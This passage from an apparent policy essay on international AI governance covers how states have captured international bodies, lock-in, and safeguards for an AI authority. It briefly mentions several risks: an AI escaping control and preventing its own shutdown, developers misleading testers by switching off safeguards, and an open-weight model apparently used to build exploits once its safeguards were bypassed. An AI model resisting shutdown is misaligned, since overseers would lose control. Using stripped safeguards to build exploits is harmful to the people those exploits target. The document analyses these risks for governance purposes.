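Defenders of rivalry can reply that AI can have more than two independent centres. Most Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, as Luong reports, so a ministry in Kenya can run a capable model on its own computers without permission from the US or Chinese government.

However, although an open model makes its users more independent, they still need chips to run it and rely on its developer for the next version. The developer could stop releasing new versions openly. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models to themselves, and Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party sets these companies' long-term direction.

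Open models spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. CAISI points out that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its safeguards. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use Firefox security fixes to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. Developers had published these fixes, but users had not yet received them. A country that downloads such a model to escape dependence on the United States is still exposed to attacks by others who have downloaded it.

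Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized countries to build frontier models together. They argue that a country like Sweden must otherwise either depend on foreign AI that its supplier may withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind. In a partnership, members would pool their chips, energy, researchers and data. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity, and another member more computing power. Members would have guaranteed access to the models and a say in how carefully the partnership trained them. Unlike MacAskill's coalition, this one would not give the United States a majority of the votes.

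Until recently, a large training run needed a huge number of chips in one place and more electricity than any single European site could supply. Distributed training lets data centres in different countries work on the same run, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest frontier models. Distributed training also doesn't give Europe more chips, and they expect Europe to remain well behind the United States in computing power through 2030.

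Other researchers are more doubtful about national independence in AI. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries" and recommends that they cooperate and build enough expertise to influence systems they don't fully control. Segal wonders whether AI sovereignty is unrealistic for middle powers, because he thinks they may never catch up if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

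A partnership could be useful without catching up completely. Suppose again that the United States has a 20 percent chance of becoming an autocracy. If a democratic partnership also had advanced AI and faced the same risk independently, the chance that no democratic developer remained would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. A partnership with a tenth of America's computing power would also be unlikely to dominate anyone if it became autocratic, so it could provide a refuge at little added risk. But a partnership that small could do little to stop a larger power that had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

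## How one actor can capture an international body

A partnership of mid-sized countries would need a board, a budget and a headquarters, and its largest member could try to control all three. The strongest member of a worldwide authority or an AGI coalition could do the same. No international AI authority exists yet, but governments have tried to control other international bodies for eighty years. They have used votes and vetoes, funding, appointments, control over information, the powers of the host country and informal pressure, often several at once.

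### Votes, vetoes and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under international control. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented the plan to a new UN commission. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would also license and inspect less dangerous work and do its own research. The plan is the closest precedent for a strong AI authority because it combined verification, licensing and a joint project in one body.

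Most of the plan came from an earlier report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. They wanted to spread the authority's plants among many countries, so that a state that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little and alert everyone else. MacAskill's proposal to keep half of a coalition's computing power outside the United States follows the same reasoning. Baruch added sanctions for states that broke the rules and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator.

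The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto. The Soviet Union could usually count on about six votes among the UN's 51 founding members, so the United States and its friends would have won almost any majority vote, including votes on what inspectors did inside the Soviet Union. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the last stage, after other countries had opened their mines and laboratories. Gromyko proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. At the end of December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The authority never came into being, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

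The veto may not have decided the outcome. Stalin already had a bomb programme and would probably have refused foreign inspectors under any voting rule. Acheson thought Baruch's clause was pointless, because punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. But the dispute exposed a problem that any AI authority would share. A veto lets one state paralyse the authority, but without vetoes, a state that expects to lose every vote will consider the authority captured from the start. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of paralysis in their draft treaty, which gives both the United States and China a veto. MacAskill accepts that China may stay out of his coalition, in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the vote.

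### Votes for sale

A state that lacks the votes to win may be able to buy them. The UN General Assembly elects ten of the Security Council's 15 members for two-year terms, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) compared the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001, allowing for changes that affected all countries.

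Kuziemko and Werker found that a seat on the UN Security Council brought a country 59 percent more American aid on average. They ranked the years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Council. In the third of years with the most coverage, the increase was nearly 170 percent, and in the third with the least, there was essentially none.

The timing of the aid counts against more innocent explanations, such as a Security Council seat drawing attention to a poor country's needs, or countries winning seats when they are becoming more prominent anyway. Aid rose in the year of the election and fell back almost as soon as the term ended. Countries begin campaigning for seats years in advance, so they could not have timed their terms to coincide with a crisis. The United States also punished Yemen, then a member, by cutting its aid after it refused to support the use of force against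 Iraq.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, recorded 36,550 votes that members cast on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Only the temporary members that voted with the United States received extra money, which is hard to explain if the seat merely draws attention to a country's needs.

Friendly countries tended to get American aid directly, while less friendly ones got loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. When Bangladesh was on the Council in 1979, its American aid fell, but the IMF's loan commitments to it rose from nothing to $85 million, and then to $400 million the next year. In November 1990 China abstained on the resolution authorising force against Iraq instead of vetoing it. According to a member of Congress whom Dreher, Lang and colleagues quote, the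 US government then unblocked a $140 million World Bank loan to China.

Two earlier studies found a similar pattern without looking at individual votes. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) covered 157 countries and found that temporary Council members got more World Bank projects, though not larger loans. A companion study, *Global horse trading*, covered 197 countries and found that temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. It also found some evidence that the IMF set them fewer conditions.

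One elected member rarely decides the outcome, so it is surprising that anyone would pay for these votes. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation of how often each member would turn a losing coalition into a winning one if the members joined in every possible order. The figure is 19.6 percent for each permanent member and less than 0.2 percent for each elected member. Dreher, Lang and colleagues suggest that the United States is paying for legitimacy. They cite research showing that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points.

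Votes in an AI authority might be even easier to buy. A country with no AI industry has little direct stake in whether a particular American training run gets a licence, but it might badly want chips or access to a good model.

### Funding, appointments and the removal of José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and checks that states destroy their chemical weapons. Its members reappointed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by acclamation in May 2000. Less than two years later, the United States asked him to resign.

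American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money, ignoring member states and seeking work outside the agency's mandate. By then the agency was carrying out only 55 percent of its planned inspections, which Bustani blamed on chronic underfunding (Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). Bustani and some Brazilian and American officials gave another explanation, that Washington feared the agency would get in the way of its plans to invade Iraq (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*). The two accounts could both be true, since a government can have real complaints about an official it also finds inconvenient.

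The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's $60 million annual budget, or about $13 million. An OPCW official told Brugger that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), an informal account of a briefing for the agency's American employees, records a much blunter threat. Mahley, the American representative, reportedly said that there would be no more money unless Bustani resigned, and that his government was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The account is second-hand and unsigned, but it fits what happened later. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the United States had paid its annual contribution in full by 15 May, a little over three weeks after Bustani's removal.

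The voting rules also helped the United States. On 21 March 2002, 17 members of the agency's Executive Council supported an American motion calling on Bustani to resign, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of all Council members, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The United States then called a special conference of all the member states, where abstentions did not count. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The winning side had 87 percent of the votes cast but only a third of the agency's 145 members. Abstentions would not count under WAICO's two-thirds rule either.

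Bustani's behaviour suggests how pressure can work before anyone votes. On 5 April he wrote to all 145 foreign ministers that he would not give large contributors special treatment. According to Mahley's *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (2002), he privately offered the same day to let the United States choose his next deputy. Mahley was arguing for Bustani's dismissal and quoted only parts of the document. But if the quotation is fair, Bustani was publicly defending the agency's independence while offering to give up some of it to keep his job.

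Bustani challenged his dismissal before the Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the judges ruled the dismissal unlawful. They held that fixed terms protect the heads of international bodies, and that member states may not end a term whenever they like. Serious misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after an independent and impartial body had heard the official's defence. The judges awarded Bustani his salary until May 2005, when his term would have ended, and 50,000 euros for moral injury.

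The ruling did not return Bustani to his job. He had not asked for it back, and a successor had been doing it for a year. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so all its members bore the cost of the unlawful dismissal, including those that had voted against it. The ruling may have made later dismissals harder to justify.

A state can also put pressure on an international body by blocking appointments rather than removing officials. Third World Network reports that the United States held up the choice of a new head of the WTO in 2020 and dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden won that year's presidential election. The United States had already disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking appointments to it.

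### Who supplies the facts

Police forces in 196 countries exchange information through Interpol. At a country's request, Interpol can publish a red notice asking police elsewhere to find a wanted person and, usually, hold them for extradition. No country has to comply, but a notice can still lead to border stops, refused visas and trouble with banks, according to *INTERPOL's Red Notices*, a 2025 law article. Interpol's constitution bars it from taking part in political cases. Its staff check each request, but they rely heavily on the requesting country for the facts.

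Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*, based on thousands of leaked documents, reports that Russia had more red notices in circulation than any other country in September 2024. Interpol's review commission examined 194 files linked to Russia that year and found that close to half broke the rules. The commission mostly looks at files that someone has complained about, so this doesn't mean that half of all Russian notices are abusive. But some abuses never reach the commission, because many people don't learn of a notice until police stop them and others can't afford a lawyer.

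Interpol's staff do catch many bad requests. They rejected or cancelled 2,462 notices and similar alerts in 2024, 54 percent more than the year before, according to Red Notice Monitor. Governments then look for channels with fewer checks. While Belarus was under extra supervision, it listed an opposition figure's car as stolen, and police arrested her at the border between Albania and Greece. Interpol later deleted 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its database.

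Interpol can also restrict a country's access to its systems. *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL* (Magri, Bromund and Grossman, 2026) describes a country that broke the rules in 30 to 40 percent of its notices over six months, many of them aimed at activists and critics. Extra checks reportedly brought the figure to zero within two years. Interpol has never named the country, and Magri and colleagues think this secrecy protects abusers and weakens deterrence. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* reports that Interpol quietly dropped some of its measures against Russian misuse in 2025.

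Russia has used Interpol's credibility to pursue people whom foreign police would be less likely to stop at Moscow's request alone, although it hasn't captured the organization. An AI inspectorate would face a similar danger if it relied on American intelligence to decide which Chinese sites to search, or on Chinese intelligence to decide which American ones. The state supplying the intelligence could direct suspicion at its rival even if it controlled no votes.

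### Headquarters and back channels

The United States has about 17 percent of the votes at the IMF, but the political scientist Randall Stone argues that it "runs the show", according to PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. His book *Controlling Institutions* (2011) draws on the IMF's archives, interviews with staff and directors, and records of loan conditions. He traces American influence to a weak Executive Board and a strong management, which give Washington a back channel.

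The IMF's board usually works by consensus, and management writes the loan proposals. Managers know what the US Treasury will dislike and can change a proposal before the board sees it. Dreher, Lang and colleagues point out that the US also benefits from having the IMF and the World Bank headquartered in Washington, because American officials can easily take part in important discussions. This influence doesn't appear in voting records, so a study of the IMF's formal rules would miss most of it.

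*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) explains why weaker states let a powerful state take temporary control of an international organisation. The powerful state has good alternatives to the organisation, so nobody believes it will obey a rule that badly hurts it. The others let it take control when it has strong interests at stake, and in return they get a larger formal say in ordinary business than their power would justify. If the powerful state took control too often, the organisation would lose its legitimacy and weaker members would have less reason to stay.

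This bargain would be harder to keep in an AI authority. It works at the IMF because the leading state cares intensely about only a few decisions, such as a loan to an important ally in a crisis. If Washington and Beijing regarded every large training run as a matter of national security, they would want exceptions all the time.

A host country also controls who can reach an institution's offices. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva and heard him there. An AI authority couldn't move a secure data centre as easily as diplomats can move a debate, which they can do in a few weeks. The American order of June 2026 against Anthropic also covered foreigners inside the United States. If an authority had based its testers in San Francisco, most of them would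 have had to stop work on two of the company's models.

### Bodies that refused

Strong members do not always get their way. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly promised "rich rewards" to temporary members of the Security Council, but it couldn't get a resolution authorising the war. It later opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who had reported before the war that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. Few governments would help remove an official who had been right, and the agency's board reappointed him in 2005.

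Courts are better protected from government pressure than most other international bodies. Stone notes that judges must justify their rulings with legal reasoning, so a government that openly pressures them looks illegitimate. This helps explain why the WTO's judges could rule against the United States so often. The United States then turned to pressure through appointments, so protecting a body from one form of pressure may only lead a strong state to use another.

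An institution that refuses a powerful member's demands can also be sidelined. The United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, and Stone thinks it marginalised the Council for failing to support American policy there and in the former Yugoslavia. At the IMF he sees the opposite danger, that the Fund has followed American preferences so closely that it has lost much of its legitimacy in poorer countries. An AI authority that ruled against its strongest member might keep its independence but lose its influence over the country with the most advanced models.

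### One target or many

Dividing an authority's powers among several bodies does not clearly protect against capture. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the record of central and divided international institutions and found arguments on both sides. A single body may be easier to capture because lobbyists have only one place to go. But when there are many bodies, powerful governments and companies have an advantage because they can afford to send people to all of them.

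Suppose it costs $300,000 a year to follow one international body closely, and a charity has $600,000 a year to spend while an AI company has $6 million. If there is only one body, the charity can afford to follow it, but the company can spend ten times as much on the same officials. If there are 20, the company can spend only $300,000 on each, but the charity can afford to follow just two.

Cihon and colleagues cite companies' undue influence on the World Health Organization (WHO) during the 2009 flu pandemic as an example of how a single body can be captured. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that some of the experts behind the WHO's earlier advice on flu drugs had taken money from the drugs' makers. An independent review later found no evidence that commercial interests had affected the WHO's decisions, so the case is better evidence of a conflict of interest than of capture.

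Cihon and colleagues use intellectual property to show how powerful states can choose among many international bodies. Rich countries did not want a UN trade and development body to set the rules, because poorer countries had more influence there. They moved the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over poorer countries' protests. Cihon and colleagues note that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind. AI companies may have begun to choose their forums too. Leading firms joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give the UN's internet forum the same priority.

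Cihon and colleagues say that whether centralization is better than fragmentation depends on an institution's design. They warn that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" if it blocked better ones. For now, they recommend watching whether the existing bodies start to work together.

A divided system fails completely only if every part fails at once, which is an advantage when the parts are independent. Twenty AI institutes would not be independent if they all needed permission from the same three companies to test a model. Any one of those companies could then influence the whole network by deciding which institutes got access and on what terms.

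### Capturing an AI authority

All six routes would be open to someone who wanted to control an AI authority.

| Route | How it might work |
|---|---|
| Votes and vetoes | A leading state offers chips to small members that vote to exempt its companies |
| Funding | A company pays for the authority's computers and threatens to stop |
| Appointments | A leading state blocks every candidate for chief inspector who favours strict limits |
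| Information | A developer gives testers a weaker version of its model than the one it uses itself |
| Host state | The host government bars foreign testers from a model on security grounds |
| Informal pressure | A leading state hints that it will leave unless a training run goes ahead |

States would be the most likely to capture an international body by most of these routes, as they have been in the past, but companies could afford to compete with them. Leading the Future, an American campaign fund, started with about as much money, adjusted for inflation, as the OPCW's annual budget at the time of Bustani's removal.

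Compared with earlier international bodies, an AI authority would be weakest in its access to information. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium themselves, and chemical weapons inspectors can take a sample and send it to an independent laboratory. But a tester has to get a closed AI model from the company that made it. The company may choose which version to hand over, how long the tester has, and whether to switch off the safeguards that hide what the model can do. Even an honest company will know better than an outsider how to get the best performance out of its model, so a brief outside test can easily miss a dangerous ability.

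An authority would also depend on these companies for staff. Much of the expertise in training and testing frontier models is inside a few firms, which can pay far more than an international body. A tester who hopes to work for one of them later has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody offers a bribe. The authority could hire former employees, but they might own shares in the companies they were judging. National regulators, such as those in banking, face the same problem, but an international body usually has less money and can't compel witnesses to testify.

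Model access is also harder to replace than money. If the United States had stopped paying the OPCW in 2002, other members could in principle have made up the $13 million a year. But no other member could supply access to an American company's unreleased model. An authority that offended the company or its government might no longer be able to examine the most advanced models. It could also lose access without offending anyone, as NATO did with Mythos 5 in June.

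An AI authority would be harder to fool because rival companies would have a reason to report one another's tricks, employees sometimes speak out, and anyone can test a model whose weights are public. Counting chips depends less on a company's goodwill than testing models does, because a large data centre is hard to hide. So a company would find it harder to capture an agency that verified limits on computing power than one that judged whether finished models were safe. But the verification agency would have more power over states, so states would try harder to capture it.

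### When bias becomes entrenched control

Most of the cases above show biased decisions more than entrenched control. The United States paid for the support of countries such as Bangladesh only while they sat on the Security Council. Bias can also shrink. Stone describes research by Morrison showing that the World Bank favoured developing countries with seats on its board, but less so after reforms.

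The IMF is closer to entrenched control than the OPCW is. Changing its voting shares or amending its founding agreement takes 85 percent of the votes, so the United States, with 17 percent, can block either. Other members can object to a biased loan, and can borrow or lend elsewhere, but they can't remove the American veto without American consent.

International bodies can also entrench rulers inside their own countries, without anyone having captured the body. In *Clubs of Autocrats* (2022), the political scientist Maria Debre found that authoritarian governments between 1946 and 2010 lasted longer if they belonged to regional organisations with more autocratic members. Membership helped them survive protests and dissent but not military coups, perhaps because rulers are less afraid that a neighbour's coup will spread to them. A statistical study can't completely rule out the possibility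 that regimes that were already secure were more likely to join such organisations.

When protests spread across Kazakhstan in January 2022, the president asked a Russian-led military alliance for help, and it sent about 2,500 troops. They left within weeks, and the government stayed in power. An AI organisation made up mainly of authoritarian states could similarly help its members stay in power by sharing tools for surveillance and censorship. Each government might keep its full vote in such a body while its citizens lost what influence they had.

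Bias in an AI authority could turn into entrenched control more easily than bias in a lender, because small advantages can add up. Suppose a captured licensing body delays one country's training runs by three months every year and lets its rival's go ahead on time. After four years the first country is a year further behind, which is more than the present gap between American and Chinese models. It still has its vote and its right to complain under the same rules, but winning a vote will no longer help if its rival has gained a decisive strategic advantage in the meantime.

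## Which mistakes could be undone, and which safeguards would help

The capture of an international AI authority could become permanent, but rivalry between states could also cause irreversible losses. The two arrangements differ both in how often they would go wrong and in which mistakes they could make permanent.

### Bostrom's singleton

The most extreme kind of institution that nobody can remove is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and it controls important matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It would not have to run people's daily lives, and might only keep the peace and leave its inhabitants to pursue their own goals,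 much as a liberal state does.

An authority that only set standards, inspected data centres or licensed training runs would not be a singleton, because its strongest members could defy it. A joint project could become one if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, and so could a single government that won the race without a treaty.

Bostrom thinks a singleton's main advantage is that it could solve problems independent states may be unable to solve, such as a dangerous arms race. It could also stop one state or small group from using a technological lead against everyone else. The winner of an arms race might become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that one created beforehand could share the benefits more equally.

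The main danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". Defenders of rivalry rely on mechanisms such as emigration and the example of better-run neighbours, and Bostrom accepts that these would not work against a bad singleton. A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, but that would be its own choice. Bostrom adds that a singleton with advanced surveillance might be stable for ever.

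### The argument from a vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a reason to accept some of this danger. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. With today's population, that would be at least 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city.

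The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
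- People and governments have varied motives. Many are selfish, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

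The remedy depends on who would use the technology. Bostrom thinks states might need extremely effective policing to stop individuals from using it. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor for suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 per person a year, states could monitor everyone for less than 1 percent of world output.

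Policing would not help if the states themselves were the danger. A new weapon might give a large advantage to whichever state attacked first, so each would have a reason to attack even though all would be better off if none did. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that could create this situation. Only strong global governance could reliably prevent such attacks. An easily made pathogen might require both policing and global governance, because one country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger all the others.

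The argument supports a strong AI authority only if AI turns out to be dangerous in one of these ways. It does not support a world regulator for hiring software, since a failure to cooperate there would not devastate civilisation. It also does not require the authority to be fair. Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose its will in an emergency could, in theory, serve as that authority.

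Bostrom acknowledges that his remedies are dangerous. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions, and it could make everyone else more timid. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress", because the government might never allow an experiment that revealed a better system. Even a surveillance system that states built but left mostly unused would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warns against relying too much on governance.

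Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build the institution after a black ball (a technology that by default destroys civilization) appeared. Governments need years to negotiate, while a dangerous discovery might spread in days. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades in fear of nuclear war and still achieved only limited disarmament. But an institution built early may guard against the wrong danger, and anyone who captured it would have more time to learn how to use it. Bostrom suggests that governments might start with partial measures in the riskiest fields, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

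### How AI could keep an institution's goals fixed

Institutions have always drifted from their founders' aims. Leaders die, successors disagree, and officials reinterpret old documents. Caplan thought succession was the weak point of totalitarian rule. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could remove these sources of change. The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse, whether or not anyone intended it.

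Their argument begins with storage. An institution could record its goals in great detail as digital data, keep copies in many places and regularly correct any copy that differed from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption in any year. A single copy would last 100 years on average. If the institution kept nine copies and repaired them every year, it would lose the data only if at least five failed in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 80 million in any given year.

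A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous. Judges today argue about what the framers of an eighteenth-century constitution would have thought of mobile phones. An AGI-based institution could preserve an AI system that understood the founders' intentions and consult it about each new case. If human brains could be emulated on computers, the institution could consult digital copies of the founders.

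The institution would then need loyal staff. It could use AI systems, which would not grow old, and copy the ones it trusted. If a system's goals began to change as it learned, others could detect this and restart it from a stored version, which today's institutions cannot do with people who change their minds.

Finally, the institution would have to survive outside attacks. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

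Finnveden and colleagues mostly argue that lock-in would be feasible, rather than likely. They also assume that developers can solve alignment, which nobody yet knows how to do for AI much more capable than people. Lock-in could be used for good. An institution might permanently ban biological weapons or guarantee free elections, and the elections would let future generations change most other things.

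Even without a single ruler, rival powers might lock in a division of the world or of space. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives the far-future example of dividing up star systems, where the first allocation would strongly influence the final one. If AI causes explosive technological progress, Forethought expects many of the technologies that make arrangements last to arrive close together.

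An AI authority would become dangerous once it, or whoever had captured it, no longer needed people who could refuse orders. Its members might be able to dissolve it easily in its first years but be unable to do so later, even if the treaty had not changed.

### What rivalry could make permanent

War is the most familiar irreversible loss. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage within months might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, though the survivors could still rebuild and change how they governed themselves, as Germany and Japan did after 1945. An authority would make such a war less likely if it slowed the race, but enforcing its rules could also start one, since the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted lets members bomb a violator's data centres.

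Losing control of AI might leave nobody able to rebuild. If an AI far more capable than people pursued its own goals and prevented anyone from switching it off, free countries could not reverse this, however many there were. Having many independent states also does little to prevent it, because one developer's error may be enough. A joint project could make the same error, but it would have more time to avoid it if no rival were close behind.

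The race could also end with one state permanently dominating the others. For people elsewhere, this might be as bad as the capture of a world government, and it could be worse in one respect, because the winner would never have promised them anything or given them a vote. If no state can gain so large a lead, most mistakes caused by rivalry are easier to correct. A country can repeal a careless law or copy its neighbour's better one, although it can't recall a model once the developer has published the weights.

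An international AI authority could be too strict or too weak. If it halted safe research, members could lift the halt, but they could not bring back patients who died waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to find. If it were too weak, members could strengthen it only if they had time to act before the danger caused harm. Anyone who captured the authority could keep control permanently if they had enough force. Members can leave or ignore a captured authority as long as they still have their own armies, chips and experts.

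The choice between arrangements therefore depends on several disputed facts.

| Belief | Arrangement it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No state can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and AI mostly harms people where it is used | Rival states | Governments can copy what works, and people can leave what doesn't |
| One unsafe training run could cause a worldwide catastrophe, and inspectors could detect it | Common authority | A rule that some developers can avoid would not prevent the catastrophe |
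| Whoever builds AGI first will dominate, and the United States and China will not share control | Coalition project | Several governments could restrain the winner |
| Tests can find dangers before release, and governments will enforce one another's findings | Many linked authorities | Institutes can correct one another, and a captor would need to control several |
| Any body that can enforce limits will soon have AI that makes it impossible to remove | Rival states or many linked authorities | Capture of a single strong body would be permanent |

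If a single training run could be catastrophic and a strong enforcer would become impossible to remove, none of the arrangements would be safe as it stands. Much would then depend on whether safeguards could keep that enforcer under its members' control.

### A captor with a majority and the data centres

Safeguards are easier to judge when we specify who is trying to capture the institution. Suppose nine countries create a body that licenses large training runs, inspects data centres and trains its own AI. The United States has 52 percent of the votes, and the other eight members have 6 percent each. All the body's data centres are in the United States. A later American government decides to use the body to dominate the other members.

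No voting rule can stop a host country from sending soldiers into a data centre. Split keys and kill switches, which MacAskill proposed for his coalition, might make a seized data centre useless, and moving some data centres abroad would limit what the host could seize. Most other safeguards help earlier, while the host still wants its actions to look lawful and needs other countries' money, chips or experts.

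The treaty could give the body a narrow mandate, limiting it to training runs above a certain size and forbidding it to interfere in trade, speech or ordinary policing. It would then be unlawful for the United States to withhold a licence from Japan to force it to accept a trade deal. This fits Bostrom's argument, which supports strong global powers only where failing to cooperate would be devastating.

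A narrow mandate would slow the project's response to new dangers, because members would have to amend the treaty whenever a risk fell outside the mandate. The mandate would also fail if the majority could decide what it meant. An American majority might declare that almost anything affects AI safety, so members would need an independent court to settle disputes. The mandate would also limit the project's own AI much less than it would limit the licences, since AGI could do nearly any kind of work.

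**Supermajorities.** If licences needed two-thirds of the votes, the United States would have to win over three of the other eight members, which would give it 70 percent. If they needed 80 percent, it would have to win over five. Either rule would prevent the United States from approving a dangerous American training run alone. But it could try to offer chips or access to models in exchange for the missing votes, much as it rewarded temporary members of the Security Council with aid.

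A higher threshold also makes a bad decision harder to reverse. Suppose the United States persuades three members to exempt its military laboratories from inspection. If repealing the exemption also takes two-thirds of the votes, the United States can block repeal indefinitely with its own 52 percent.

A treaty could make dangerous work harder to start than to stop. Exemptions could lapse every year unless two-thirds of members voted to renew them, and any three members could be allowed to suspend a training run. But three members could then halt useful work to extract a concession, and a country outside the body might catch up if it kept working in the meantime.

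Forethought wants any AGI coalition to start on temporary terms because an expiry date forces the United States to seek its partners' consent again. The date achieves little if the old terms continue when members cannot agree on new ones, as could happen under MacAskill's draft treaty. If the coalition dissolves instead, the host country may keep the data centres. The treaty would have to specify in advance who gets the chips and the models, and members would need a way to enforce that division.

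A fixed date may also come too late if AI improves quickly. Another Forethought proposal would start negotiations when AI reached certain capabilities. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would cause. Forethought doubts whether enforcement would work, and the host would be the first to know that its AI had reached the threshold. Any deadline may also lead staff and investors to leave a body that could soon close, and members to prepare to compete again.

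### How the United States let go of ICANN

The United States has voluntarily given up control of a global institution, though much later than it had promised. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, began in 1998 under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote in its *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) that the American role "was intended to be temporary", but it lasted 18 years.

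The delay happened partly because few people trusted ICANN to govern itself. The Commerce Department had wanted internet users to elect some of its board. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us*, the internet scholar Milton Mueller recalls that ICANN postponed the elections for three years and reduced the number of elected seats. After critics of ICANN won some of those seats, the rest of the board isolated them, and ICANN then abolished the elections. The US government kept its control, partly because ICANN answered to nobody else.

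Other governments objected that one state had special power over a supposedly non-governmental body, and they pressed the point in late 2012 at a conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Mueller thinks this helped persuade the Obama administration to do what the United States had originally promised. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the scale of American electronic surveillance. American control of ICANN had played no part in that surveillance, but the control became much harder to defend. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What's Next for ICANN in the Absence of U.S. Oversight?* that the revelations made the administration move faster.

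In March 2014 the US government, through its telecommunications agency, NTIA, asked ICANN to organise a plan for the transfer and said it would reject any plan that put governments in charge. NTIA feared that calls for a UN takeover would grow if the United States kept its role.

ICANN also had to accept new limits on its board. The companies, technical experts and civil society groups that take part in ICANN gained the power to challenge the board's decisions and go to court if necessary. Government officials still could not be voting directors. Governments could advise the board, and rejecting advice that no government had opposed now took a 60 percent vote of the board, up from 50 percent.

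Many Americans thought the transfer was a mistake. Congress had banned the government from spending money on it, according to the Hoover Institution, and Republicans led by Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop it. Four states sued, but a federal judge in Texas refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016.

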